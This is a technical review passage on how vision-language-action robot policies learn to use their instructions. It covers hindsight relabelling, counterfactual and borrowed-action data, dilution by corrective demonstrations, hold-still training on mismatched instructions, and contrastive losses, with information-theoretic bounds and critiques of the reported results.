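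The robot made these attempts while following the original instruction g, but training treats them as attempts at the new instruction g′. An exact correction multiplies the ratio π(a|o,g′)/π(a|o,g), where o is what the robot observes, over the current step and all earlier ones. In long attempts this product becomes extremely small. Its median was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and about one product in six was too small for the computer to represent. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier steps but is far more stable. Its median was 0.94, which suggests that, at a typical step, the policy would have acted in much the same way under either instruction.

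### How much LfH improves

The main experiments used the Task change in LIBERO-PRO, which keeps the scene but changes the requested task. Xu and colleagues started from a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on a few LIBERO demonstrations, trained it separately on each of the four suites, and repeated each run with four random seeds. GRPO stopped improving after about 30 training steps, and LfH matched its performance in 6, using about a fifth as many attempts. LfH also beat a version of GRPO with a learned reward for partial progress and improved two other policies, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT.

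These averages measure improvement relative to each task's starting success rate, which can make a small absolute gain look large. On the Goal suite after 20 steps, for instance, success was 29.1% with LfH and 22.8% with GRPO, so most attempts still failed with either method.

Three control experiments help explain the gain. Xu and colleagues paraphrased the original instruction and kept its rewards, had the vision-language model rescore the original instruction, and gave random rewards to groups that would otherwise be discarded. None of these did much better than plain GRPO. The paraphrases failed, as the information argument predicts, and the other two results show that LfH does more than create differences between rewards.

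In one simulated task, "close the microwave", relabelling helped a policy that at first never succeeded. The policy kept moving a mug instead, and its success rate stayed at zero when trained with GRPO. LfH labelled the attempts with instructions such as "put the mug inside the microwave". The policy eventually closed the door in 94% of attempts and no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave. Xu and colleagues think it learned about the door and the microwave from the related tasks and applied this to the target task. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it separately from other explanations.

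They also trained a real robot arm on "put the green container in the bowl", which was not among its nine demonstrated tasks. The initial policy never succeeded and often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, the policy succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO. The difference is large, but it comes from one training run per method.

The evidence for goal binding is less clear than the evidence for faster learning. Xu and colleagues tested the policies on the same new instructions they used for training. Except in the Goal suite, where the tasks share a scene, a policy could raise its score by replacing its old habit for each scene with a new one, while still ignoring the words. LfH's extra labels work against this by rewarding different behaviour in the same scene when the instruction changes. Testing the trained policies on each scene's original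 instruction would show whether the labels work.

Xu and colleagues ran a small test of transfer, giving policies trained on the Object suite eight instructions from the Spatial suite, where the tasks and scenes were unfamiliar. LfH did better than GRPO on five instructions, tied on two and did worse on one. This is encouraging, but eight instructions are too few to establish that LfH transfers better.

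### When the label is wrong

Relabelling depends on the new instructions correctly describing what the robot did. Xu and colleagues shuffled the hindsight instructions between groups in the microwave task and left the trajectories, rewards and advantages unchanged. Success fell from 94% to 0%.

Ordinary labelling errors do less damage, but they still remove much of the information. Suppose that the robot picks up each of three cans equally often, that 69% of the labels name the right can and that the rest name one of the other two at random. The labels then carry only 0.38 bits about the behaviour instead of 1.58. DIAL's labels were about this accurate, according to human raters who checked a sample of 50 episodes. Xiao and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them:

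| Labels kept | Relabelled episodes | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ten per demonstration | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best one per demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The two least accurate sets did no better than training without relabelled data, which gave 42.5%, even though one was more than twenty times as large as the best set. Filtering clearly helped up to a point. We can't tell whether the strictest filter went too far, because the last two rows differ by only three successes in 80 trials.

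A model that writes its own labels can also describe events that didn't happen. In one of LfH's examples, the robot had been trying to put a wine bottle in a bowl, but the label described it as pouring out the bottle's contents. The list of objects does not prevent this kind of error, since the bottle and the bowl were both there. The second check, in which the model judges whether each attempt fulfils the label, could catch it, but the same model writes and checks the labels, so it may repeat its mistake.

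FineVLA's tests of video description suggest that the risk of invented actions varies greatly between models. When Qwen3-VL-Plus was not given the task's name, 28.4% of the action steps it described had not happened, compared with 7.2% when it was. For GPT-5.4, the figure was about 7% either way. Reliance on the task's name matters for relabelling because the original instruction is a poor guide to what happened in a failed attempt. LfH includes that instruction in the prompt, with a warning that the robot may have done something else.

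Accidental movements are harder to deal with. A model asked to describe a video will usually describe some action, even if the robot was idle or only hovered near an object. The "Nothing" option removes many of these cases, and Xu and colleagues found that LfH improved more slowly when they removed that option, the object list or the "unsure" answer. But LfH treats any physical contact as meaningful, so it may label an accidental knock as "move the bowl to the left side of the table". Although the label is accurate, training on it teaches the policy to move bowls by knocking them.

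## Does giving one scene several tasks force the policy to use the words?

Relabelling cannot help if the robot only ever did one thing in a scene. The remedy is to add behaviours, so that the training data pair one image with several instructions and a different action for each. A policy that ignores the instruction cannot fit this data. The extra actions are hard to obtain. A person can recreate the scene and demonstrate the other tasks, which is slow, or a model can generate actions that the robot never performed.

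### How CAST generates new behaviour

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, had models generate the actions. They developed the method mainly for wheeled robots that follow directions such as "move along the white wall", and then adapted it to a robot arm. For navigation it has four steps:

1. A simple rule cuts each recorded path wherever the robot's heading changes sharply. It labels each piece with one of six simple commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The boundaries between pieces are the decision points.
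2. At each decision point, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera image and a description of what the robot really did. It proposes other feasible instructions, each with a simple command that would begin to carry it out. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the model might propose going to a door, with the command "turn left".
3. A small policy, trained only to follow the simple commands, turns each command into an action chunk of eight steps.
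4. The chunk becomes a new ending for the recorded path, and the main policy trains on the original and new endings together.

The method depends on the small policy. A policy that could reliably generate actions for "go to the door" would need no correction, but simple commands are easier to learn because the rule computes them from the recorded actions. "Turn left" always accompanies a left turn, whatever the camera shows, so the small policy has to use its command. It still needs the image to avoid collisions.

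For the arm, Glossop and colleagues used the 60,000 trajectories of BridgeData V2 and treated subtasks such as "move the corn to the pot" as the simple commands. If the original task was to put corn in a pot and a plate was also in view, Gemini could propose putting the corn on the plate. This process produced 500,000 new instructions paired with actions.

### A lower bound on what the words add

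The earlier bounds limited from above how much an instruction can reveal about the action. Glossop and colleagues derive a bound from below. Let o be what the robot observes, ℓ the full instruction, a the action and ℓᵃ the simple command that an observer can read off the action. Once o is known, ℓᵃ depends on ℓ only through a, so it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the action does:

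I(a;ℓ|o) ≥ I(ℓᵃ;ℓ|o).

Writing the right-hand side as a difference of entropies gives

I(a;ℓ|o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ|o) − H(ℓᵃ|ℓ,o).

The first term grows as the same observation appears with more kinds of command, and the second shrinks as each instruction predicts its command more reliably. CAST aims to increase the first term and reduce the second.

Suppose that a scene comes with four equally likely commands, each with its own instruction. The first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the second is zero, so the instruction adds at least 2 bits. Now suppose that 30% of the instructions accompany the wrong command, spread evenly over the other three. Given the instruction, the four commands have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second term becomes

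−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits.

About 0.64 bits remain, so an error rate of 30% removes two-thirds of the guaranteed information.

CAST's labels had roughly this error rate. Eleven people judged 440 navigation labels and accepted about 70% of the counterfactual ones and 60% of the hindsight ones. But many of the errors differed from those in the example. The most common problem was how the motion related to the scene. In counterfactual labels, this often meant that the robot would probably hit something at the end of the motion. The end of the motion can still turn in the direction the instruction implies, so the real loss of information may be smaller.

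The argument has two weak points. The inequality applies to a command derived from the action, but in CAST, Gemini writes the command first and the small policy then acts on it. If the small policy doesn't follow the commands, they overstate the information in the data. The bound also doesn't depend on what the instructions mean. If every instruction to go left were paired with a right turn, and every instruction to go right with a left turn, the instructions would still add the full amount of information. A high value therefore shows only that a policy needs the instruction in order to fit the data, not that it has to understand the instruction.

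### What CAST improved

Glossop and colleagues compared two otherwise identical VLAs, one trained only on hindsight labels and the other also trained on the counterfactual endings. They tested navigation with 27 prompts in an office, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. For the arm, they trained the baseline on the standard task labels instead, and ran each of six tasks ten times with other objects on the table and ten times without.

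| Test | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Move along or between things | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Follow a spatial reference, such as "to the left of the pole" | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Arm tasks with other objects present | 19 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Arm tasks without other objects | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

The paper reports a navigation gain of 27 points, but its counts for each prompt work out to 50% against 17%, a gain of 33 points. It also reports a total of 35 for the arm with other objects present, but the six task counts add up to 32.

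The arm results are the better evidence about whether the policy uses language. The counterfactual data nearly doubled success when other objects were present, but made little difference when there were none and the image was enough to identify the task. Better motor skill would have helped in both conditions, so the policy was probably making more use of its instruction.

The results on individual tasks support this. With other objects present, the baseline succeeded in eight of ten trials when told to put a mushroom on a plate, but in none of 20 when told to use the pot or the cloth. It seems to default to the plate. The CAST policy succeeded eight times with the pot, twice with the cloth and four times with the plate. It did worse than the baseline only on the plate task, where the baseline's apparent default matched the instruction.

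The navigation results are harder to interpret. The baseline tended to drive around obstacles in a generic way, and most of the gain came from prompts that required more than that. Four pairs of prompts differed only in the words "left" and "right". A policy that ignored this word could still succeed in half the trials of a pair by always taking the same side. The CAST policy succeeded in 19 of 40 trials across these pairs, which is not clear evidence that it had learned to tell left from right. The baseline succeeded in 12, 10 of them on one pair about a pillar, where it passed on the correct side every time.

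Two control experiments help explain the gain. A smaller network with a conventional image encoder, trained on the same CAST data, succeeded in 44 of 135 navigation trials, almost twice as many as the baseline VLA, so the data helped even without a large pretrained model. When a vision-language model chose simple commands for the small policy at run time, the robot succeeded in only 26 trials, so having such a model choose commands does not explain the improvement.

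The new endings have no images, so the policy learns how to start turning left but not what the camera would see after the turn. From then on, it has to rely on what it learned from other recordings. In one test, a person walked in front of the robot, and success fell from 63% to about 40% because the robot often failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest the missing images and the policy's slow rate of four decisions per second as possible causes.

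### Borrowing actions from other demonstrations

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) reuse recorded actions instead of generating new ones. For example, the demonstrations might show a yellow cube going onto a yellow plate and a green cube going onto a green plate. Their method, CRAFT, takes an image from the yellow demonstration and changes the instruction to "pick the yellow cube and place it on the green plate". Nobody demonstrated that combination, but the green demonstration shows how to place a cube on the green plate.

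Copying the recorded action would not work, because the arm was in a different position at the time. CRAFT therefore gives the policy two internal representations, one of the skill it needs now and one of the visible state. It computes the skill representation from the altered instruction, combines it with the state representation from the green demonstration, and trains the policy to reproduce the action recorded in that demonstration. Yang and colleagues report that, with CRAFT, three VLAs in simulation and π0.5 on a real robot succeeded more often on combinations that were not demonstrated. The method assumes that all tasks follow the same sequence of operations and that the data contain every individual skill.

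### LangGap's diagnosis

In LangGap, Hou and Zhao used complete demonstrations of the alternative tasks, and the results were much less encouraging. They first built a benchmark by keeping LIBERO's layouts and writing 59 new feasible tasks for them, to compare with the 40 original tasks. Over 20 trials per task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | New tasks | π0.5's success |
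|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of two identical bowls to use | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

The 0% success rate comes from 260 trials in which the instruction named, for example, the stove instead of the plate. Among the higher figures, success was 1.9% when the new instruction replaced the bowl with a ramekin or a box of cookies, but 37.7% with new objects in the LIBERO-Object scenes. Hou and Zhao think the policy succeeds when a new task resembles one it has already learned.

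The tasks with new destinations are not too hard in themselves. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an auxiliary loss to raise another policy's success on the same 13 tasks by 57.7 points, without any demonstrations of those tasks.

### When corrective data stops helping

Hou and Zhao then wrote controllers to demonstrate 16 of the new tasks, about 150 times each, and fine-tuned π0.5 on five different mixtures.

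| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 new and 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 new and 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new and 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Every tested task was also in the training data, so even the successes are not evidence of transfer. Hou and Zhao attribute the 90% to memorization, which seems right because a policy trained on a single task doesn't need the words to tell tasks apart.

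The paper calls the fall from 28% to 4% dilution. The 40 original tasks mostly reward the policy for recognising the scene, and their demonstrations far outnumber the few that penalise it for doing so. With 16 new tasks, leaving out the original 40 did not solve the problem. The policy lost the partial success it had started with and did not learn the new tasks.

The two mixtures that included all the original tasks also did little to improve success on the rest of the benchmark. Success over all 59 new tasks was 22.8% after training on five of them and 20.4% after training on 16, about the same as before. Success on new destinations rose from zero to 6.2% with the five-task mixture and 5.0% with the 16-task mixture, while success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%, respectively.

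Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs have a fundamental limitation, but their training set-up could also explain the results. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and this may limit how much training can change a policy's existing behavior. Each update also used only eight examples, which means that few updates can have included two different tasks from the same scene.

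The amount of training per demonstration also differed. Both runs with five new tasks lasted 200,000 updates, or 1.6 million examples. Spread evenly, that is about 5,300 examples per demonstration in the smaller dataset of 300 and 800 in the larger one of about 2,000. Sampling the corrective demonstrations more often from the larger dataset would separate the effect of training on them less from the effect of including the original tasks. Fang and colleagues, whose real-robot data were also dominated by the usual tasks, used guidance at inference instead.

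The dilution itself, a difference between 14 and 2 successes in 50 trials, is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for 16 tasks come from only five trials per task, so the rise from 26.2% to 27.5% is too small to be meaningful. Each mixture also seems to have been trained only once, and another run might have given a different result.

The experiments by Guo and colleagues make it less likely that the model itself is the limit. Most of their training scenes had 16 tasks each, and π0.5 completed about 80% to 100% of its trials on trained tasks. It did so with about 170 examples per demonstration, compared with about 670 in Hou and Zhao's run on 16 new tasks. Guo and colleagues used simpler objects and batches of 32, so the two experiments are not closely matched. Still, π0.5 can evidently learn 16 tasks in one scene, so Hou and Zhao's 6.2% is probably due partly to how they trained it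 or to their scripted demonstrations.

### Using the words without understanding them

Guo and colleagues forced π0.5 to use the words by giving each scene several tasks, as its poor results with blank instructions showed. But the policy still did much worse when layouts were rearranged or instructions were recombined.

More data of the same kind did not close this gap. When Guo and colleagues increased the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50, the intent score rose from 88.4% to 93.6% on trained tasks and from 33.5% to 37.8% on recombined instructions, so the gap stayed at about 55 points. Using five wordings per task instead of one raised the score in rearranged layouts from 72.8% to 79.0% but barely changed the score on recombined instructions.

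Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain why. Several tasks per scene make the image insufficient for choosing a behaviour. But if each instruction always accompanies the same movement, the instruction alone is sufficient. In the notation used for relabelling, where b is the behaviour and v the opening image,

I(b;v|ℓ) ≤ H(b|ℓ).

If each instruction has only one behaviour, the right-hand side is zero, and the image does not help the policy choose. With four objects in one fixed layout, the instruction adds 2 bits of information about the behaviour beyond what the image provides, but the image adds nothing once the instruction is known. A policy can fit these data by memorising which movement goes with each of the four sentences.

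One study changed LIBERO tasks, mostly in ways that required a new movement, and labelled 381 attempts by π0.5. The model repeated the original task's behaviour in 52% of them and carried out a different training task in another 15%. On LIBERO-Goal, a new instruction often led it to perform the wrong one of the ten training tasks.

One remedy is to show the policy the same instruction in different scenes that call for different movements. In simulation, researchers mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path to match, replayed it and kept the replays that succeeded. They also put each demonstration and its counterpart in the same training update. Together, these changes raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% on LIBERO-PRO's test with swapped object positions. Most of the gain came from the generated data, while pairing the demonstrations added two to five points on three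 of the four suites.

In a trial on a real robot arm, variety mattered more than quantity. Chen and colleagues trained each policy on 400 demonstrations, and success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials with the usual kind of data to 35 of 40 with theirs. But the trial tested whether the policy could find an object that had moved, not whether it could follow a new instruction.

The policy must also be able to tell from the image which movement is right. An early version mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back. The required movement changed, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

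### Many scenes as well as many tasks

Varying both the instruction and the scene is not always enough. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, put five objects on a simulated table and told the robot which one to grasp. In one experiment, each object appeared in only three of five regions during training. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials when the objects were in their familiar regions and in none when they were in the other two. The gripper finished within five centimetres of the instructed object in every trial with familiar regions, but in only 2% of those with unfamiliar ones. The policy seems to have learned where to look for each object without learning to recognise it elsewhere.

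They also scattered the objects over the whole table, which removed any link between an object and a region. SmolVLA then succeeded in only 2% of trials, even with 100,000 demonstrations. Much of this failure was a lack of skill, since the robot grasped any object at all in only 12% of trials. But it ended with the correct object in only about one in six of those grasps, close to the one in five expected from a random choice among five objects. π0.5 grasped an object in 15% of trials and ended with the right one in 6%, a better ratio but still a poor result.

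The best evidence for transfer comes from Ji and colleagues, who varied the scenes far more widely. They worked with world action models, policies that predict future video along with actions. Their generator, RoboTwin-IF, arranges objects so that several goals are feasible from the same starting image. A scripted expert then attempts each goal, and the generator checks the outcome against every goal in the scene. It keeps a task only if at least two of three attempts achieve the instructed goal and no other.

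The full collection has 68,214 tasks and 203,148 demonstrations. Ji and colleagues trained a model, OpenWAM, on part of it and tested it in 16 new scenes. Success rose from 11.1% to 47.8%, a gain that memorising one movement for each pair of scene and instruction could not have produced. However, the new scenes came from the same generator and involved only grasping, and more than half the trials still failed.

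Such data are hard to collect outside a simulator. Ji and colleagues point out that demonstrating a different task from the same starting state requires recreating that state, which is often impossible for public datasets. CAST's generated endings avoid the need to recreate the state, but they result in wrong labels and missing images.

### Why CAST and LangGap might differ

CAST improved instruction following and LangGap's training mostly did not, most plausibly because CAST's data was broader. CAST added alternatives to tens of thousands of trajectories in varied surroundings, so similar instructions recurred in different scenes. LangGap added them to a few fixed layouts, where each instruction needed only one movement.

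The proportions also differed. CAST's navigation data had 86,000 counterfactual chunks and 65,000 hindsight labels, whereas corrective demonstrations made up at most 300 of about 2,000 in LangGap's diluted run. CAST trained its policies on both kinds of data together, while LangGap started with a policy that already had strong habits. LangGap's test was also stricter because it kept the starting scene and changed the task, while few of CAST's navigation prompts paired the same scene with different tasks.

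An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the number of tasks per scene, the number of scenes per instruction and the share of corrective data in each batch. The policy, the number of demonstrations and the number of updates would stay fixed. The test would use new scenes and change only the instruction. *InstructMove* (2026) runs this kind of test in 100 fixed scenes and reports that π0.5 can use a valid description to locate a new target. This suggests that the policy already has some ability that corrective data could build on.

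A suitable score comes from *MESA* (2026), a framework for generating and scoring such tests. Its language following rate is

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the rate at which the policy completes the instructed task and D the rate at which it completes another feasible one. Counting only the trained task as the alternative, π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF give 13.2 / (13.2 + 60.9), or about 18%. The score largely sets clumsiness aside, but it needs S beside it, because a policy that completes one task correctly and fails at everything else would score 100%.

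If breadth is what matters, L in new scenes should rise with the number of scenes per instruction, even with fewer demonstrations in each scene. If dilution depends mainly on the proportions of the data, filling half of every batch with LangGap's corrective demonstrations should recover most of the 28%. If both changes fail under full fine-tuning with larger batches, Hou and Zhao's view that the limit lies in the model would be much more convincing.

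## What does a policy learn from instructions that do not match the trajectory?

CAST, LangGap and the relabelling methods all pair an instruction with actions meant to fulfil it. Their data contain few if any instructions for which the robot should do nothing, and policies trained on such data seem to lack that response. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. Every policy moved the arm in all 200 episodes, and five completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. In *InstructMove*, the policy also often grasped something when the instruction named no valid target.

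A negative pair joins a trajectory to an instruction it does not fulfil. Imitating the recorded action in such a pair would teach the policy to ignore the instruction, so researchers use these pairs in other ways. Some replace the recorded action with holding still as the training target. Others train the policy to keep matching instructions and trajectories close together in its internal representation and mismatched ones apart. A third approach leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate verifier to score its candidate actions.

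What a model can learn from a negative pair depends on where the wrong instruction comes from. Suppose a trajectory shows a robot putting a bowl on a plate in a kitchen. A model can reject "put the book in the caddy" by comparing the words with the image, because there is no book. The robot could have opened a drawer in that kitchen, so the model should have to look at what the robot did to reject "open the drawer". Most negative pairs in current work resemble the book example, because the wrong instruction usually comes from a different scene when demonstrations are paired at random.

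### Teaching a policy to hold still

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to stay still, with zero motion as the target action, when the scene lacks an object named in the instruction. They paired episodes from LIBERO-Goal with instructions from the other LIBERO suites and kept only the pairs where at least one object was missing. This gave 240 episodes with 27 mismatched instructions. These episodes made up 23% of the fine-tuning data and required no new demonstrations.

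They then ran 90 episodes with mismatched pairs from training and 90 with new ones, and measured the share of video frames in which the picture visibly changed.

| Fine-tuning data | Active frames: trained pairs | Active frames: new pairs | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle examples | 41% | 41% | 20 of 20 |
| Idle examples and ordinary demonstrations from the same scenes | 66% | 70% | 20 of 20 |
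| The same, with written rationales | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

A policy trained only on successful demonstrations kept manipulating objects in essentially every mismatched trial. Yang and colleagues judged this from videos and did not compute that policy's share of active frames, so the 41% has no measured baseline. They also say the 41% means the robot still interferes in four in ten episodes, but it is a share of frames.

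The difference came from the rationales, which are short texts, written by a vision-language model, that describe the task, the next step and the visible objects. A missing object never appears in the scene description, so learning to produce these texts encourages the policy to check whether the object named in the instruction is present.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained an output that predicts whether the instruction suits the scene and stops the robot if it does not. At first, every negative example came from a LIBERO-Goal scene and every positive one from elsewhere, so the output learned to recognise the scene rather than whether the instruction suited it, and it blocked all the feasible tasks. After they added feasible instructions for the same scenes, it blocked 166 of the 180 mismatched episodes and let all 20 feasible ones through.

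Even then, a policy could pass by holding still in that kitchen whenever the instruction isn't one of the ten familiar ones from LIBERO-Goal, because the feasible tests used those ten. Testing a new but feasible instruction would reveal this shortcut. Leap-VLA scores 20.4% on the Task change in LIBERO-PRO, against 0.8% for π0.5, but that version of Leap-VLA was trained without the idle examples, so the result is not evidence that they help.

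Jang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which only the hold-still examples differed. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. In one version, they replaced 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and trained the policy to hold still on those examples. They ran this version with three random seeds and tested every model from the same starting states.

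The ordinary version completed some task in 60.5% to 63.0% of episodes when the instruction was an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The versions trained with hold-still examples completed none in 1,800 episodes, and their success rate on the normal instructions was 91.5% to 95.0%, about the same as the ordinary version's 92.5%. The arm still drifted five centimetres or more in many episodes, especially with two of the three seeds.

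The improvement did not extend to instructions that name absent objects. On those, the new versions always started moving and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the ordinary version. They had learned to recognize non-instructions but still did not check whether an instruction was feasible.

A policy can also learn to reply in words when an instruction doesn't match the scene, as Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) show in *Do What?*. When told to close a safe in a scene with only a jar, their policy says that it sees no safe and asks whether the user means the jar. Across nine simulated tasks, their method, IVA, detected every instruction that named a plausible but absent object and about 96% of absurd instructions, such as opening an elephant. It succeeded on 42.7% of valid instructions, compared with 38.7% for a baseline that had never learned to refuse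 and detected no false instructions.

All of these methods train the policy itself, using either instructions that are wrong for the scene or text that is not an instruction. They cannot pair feasible instructions with a hold-still target, because that would teach the robot to disobey instructions it should carry out.

### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning needs no target action for the wrong instruction, so it can use feasible ones. Take a batch of N demonstrations. Let xᵢ be what the model receives from demonstration i, for example the image and the action, and let ℓᵢ be its instruction. The model computes a score s(xᵢ,ℓⱼ) for every combination, usually the cosine similarity of two learned vectors divided by a temperature. The InfoNCE loss is

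L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(xᵢ,ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ,ℓⱼ) ].

The numerator contains the score of the true instruction, and the denominator adds up the scores of all N instructions in the batch. Their ratio is the probability the model assigns to the true instruction. Most methods also compute the loss in the other direction, choosing the right demonstration for each instruction, and average the two losses.

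The loss gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(x;ℓ) ≥ log N − L.

The bound follows from the task of guessing which of the N instructions belongs to x. Before looking at x, there are log N bits of uncertainty. The demonstration carries I(x;ℓ) bits about its own instruction and none about the others, which come from unrelated demonstrations. Looking at x can therefore remove at most I(x;ℓ) bits, so the average loss L is at least log N − I(x;ℓ), and rearranging gives the bound. Because L is never negative, a batch of N can never establish more than log N bits of mutual information, which is one reason to use large batches.

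A large value need not mean that the model relates words to actions. If x consists of an image v and an action a, the information splits into two parts:

I(v,a;ℓ) = I(v;ℓ) + I(a;ℓ|v).

In most robot datasets, the image nearly determines the instruction. The mutual information between the two, I(v;ℓ), is therefore by far the larger part of the total, and a model can reach a low loss while learning almost nothing about actions.

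### A batch of four

In this example, a batch contains two demonstrations from one kitchen and two from other scenes. The model's scores do not depend on the actions. It scores an instruction 4 if it is feasible in the image and 0 otherwise.

| Demonstration | Score for "bowl" | Score for "drawer" | Score for "soup" | Score for "book" | Probability of the true instruction | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
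| Bowl onto plate, kitchen | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.491 | 1.03 |
| Opening the drawer, same kitchen | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.491 | 1.03 |
| Soup into basket | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.08 |
| Book into caddy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.948 | 0.08 |

Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e⁰ = 1, the probability for the bowl is 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6 + 1 + 1) = 0.491, and its loss is −log₂ 0.491 = 1.03 bits. For the soup, the probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 3) = 0.948. The average loss is 0.55 bits. If the average loss over many such batches were the same, the bound would be log₂ 4 − 0.55 = 1.45 bits.

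A model that also looks at the action can give a score of 4 to only the true instruction. Its loss is 0.08 in every row, and the bound rises to 1.92 bits. Looking at actions therefore adds about half a bit to the bound here, all of it from the two kitchen demonstrations. If the drawer demonstration came from a fourth scene instead, the model that ignores actions would also reach a loss of 0.08, and training would not push it to do better.

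Random batches contain few pairs like the one in the kitchen. With 1,000 equally common scenes and batches of 64, only about 6% of demonstrations would share a scene with another demonstration in their batch. Drawing the whole batch from one scene solves this, and log N − L then becomes a lower bound on I(a;ℓ|v) itself.

Good negative instructions require several demonstrated tasks per scene. If the robot only ever moved the bowl in a particular kitchen, "open the drawer" would be wrong every time that kitchen appeared. The model could memorise this without looking at the action, much as Leap-VLA's first judging output memorised which scenes were negative. To prevent that, the same instruction has to be right for one trajectory and wrong for another in the same scene. The methods that give one scene several tasks depend on the same data.

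### When the "wrong" instruction is right

InfoNCE treats every other instruction in the batch as wrong, but the trajectory sometimes fulfils one of them. These false negatives can occur when two demonstrations show the same task, or when one instruction is "pick up a can" and the other is "pick up the Coke can". If two demonstrations in a batch have the same instruction, even a perfect model can give each copy a probability of at most one half, so its loss on each is at least one bit. That is about the same as the loss on the kitchen demonstrations above, although here the model has made no mistake.

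Paraphrases and overlapping tasks do more harm as negatives than exact copies do. Because the instructions differ in wording, the model can lower its loss by linking the wording to any incidental difference between the two episodes, such as the background. This rewards the kind of shortcut that the negatives were meant to remove.

*PosA-VLA* (2025) treats examples with the same instruction as matches, which would miss paraphrases. *Robota-Embed* (2026), a method for learning shared representations of robot data, masks out invalid candidates, then picks as a negative the most similar remaining example that conflicts in task, object or action. Similar examples make more informative negatives but are also more likely to be false negatives, so the mask has to be reliable. Checking in a simulator is more dependable because it can test whether the trajectory also meets the other task's goal conditions.

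### Contrast inside the policy

Contrastive training of instruction-following agents predates VLAs. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) added a classifier to a simulated agent and trained it to distinguish an observation's true instruction from one taken from any other trajectory in the batch. Two later methods made the comparison harder. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) contrasts instructions with pairs of start and goal images, so the change between the images reflects what the robot has to do. *LACMA* (2023) contrasts each moment of an episode with the agent's other sub-goals, apparently from the same episode, so the surroundings help less in ruling them out.

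*What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022) comes closest to a direct test. The policy learned from play data and had to follow up to five instructions in a row in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark. A contrastive loss compared each instruction with a video of the whole movement, using the other instructions in the batch as negatives. All the data for this comparison came from one environment, so most of the negatives were probably about the same blocks and furniture.

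| Extra loss relating language to video | Average instructions completed in a row | All five completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 21.8% |
| Matching classifier | 2.29 | 20.9% |
| Predicting the instruction's embedding from the video, without negatives | 2.45 | 23.5% |
| Contrast with the other instructions in the batch | 2.64 | 28.3% |

With contrast, the policy completes 0.35 more instructions per chain, a gain several times the variation between random seeds. The loss that has no negatives produces nearly half of this gain, so the wrong instructions account for at most about 0.19 of it. The policy plausibly used the words more, since the benchmark resets the robot to a neutral pose before each chain so that the starting pose doesn't reveal the task. But chains can also get longer because the robot moves better.

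No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy with and without feasible negatives from the same scene, then tested both versions by changing only the instruction. Without this cleaner comparison, the case for such negatives rests mostly on the mathematics.

*A3-VLA* (2026) also trains the policy, but its contrastive loss shapes only perception and does not use the robot's action. The method first finds the image patches that stay unchanged until the gripper arrives and then change, since these are likely to show the target object. A segmentation model refines these patches and tracks them through the video. The loss then pulls the average feature of the target patches towards the instruction's representation and pushes the average feature of all the other patches away from it.

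The loss also uses the background as its negative example, rather than a wrong instruction. The policy could therefore lower the loss even if every instruction had the same representation, by moving the features of each scene's usual target towards that representation. This shortcut fails only when similar scenes appear with different targets.

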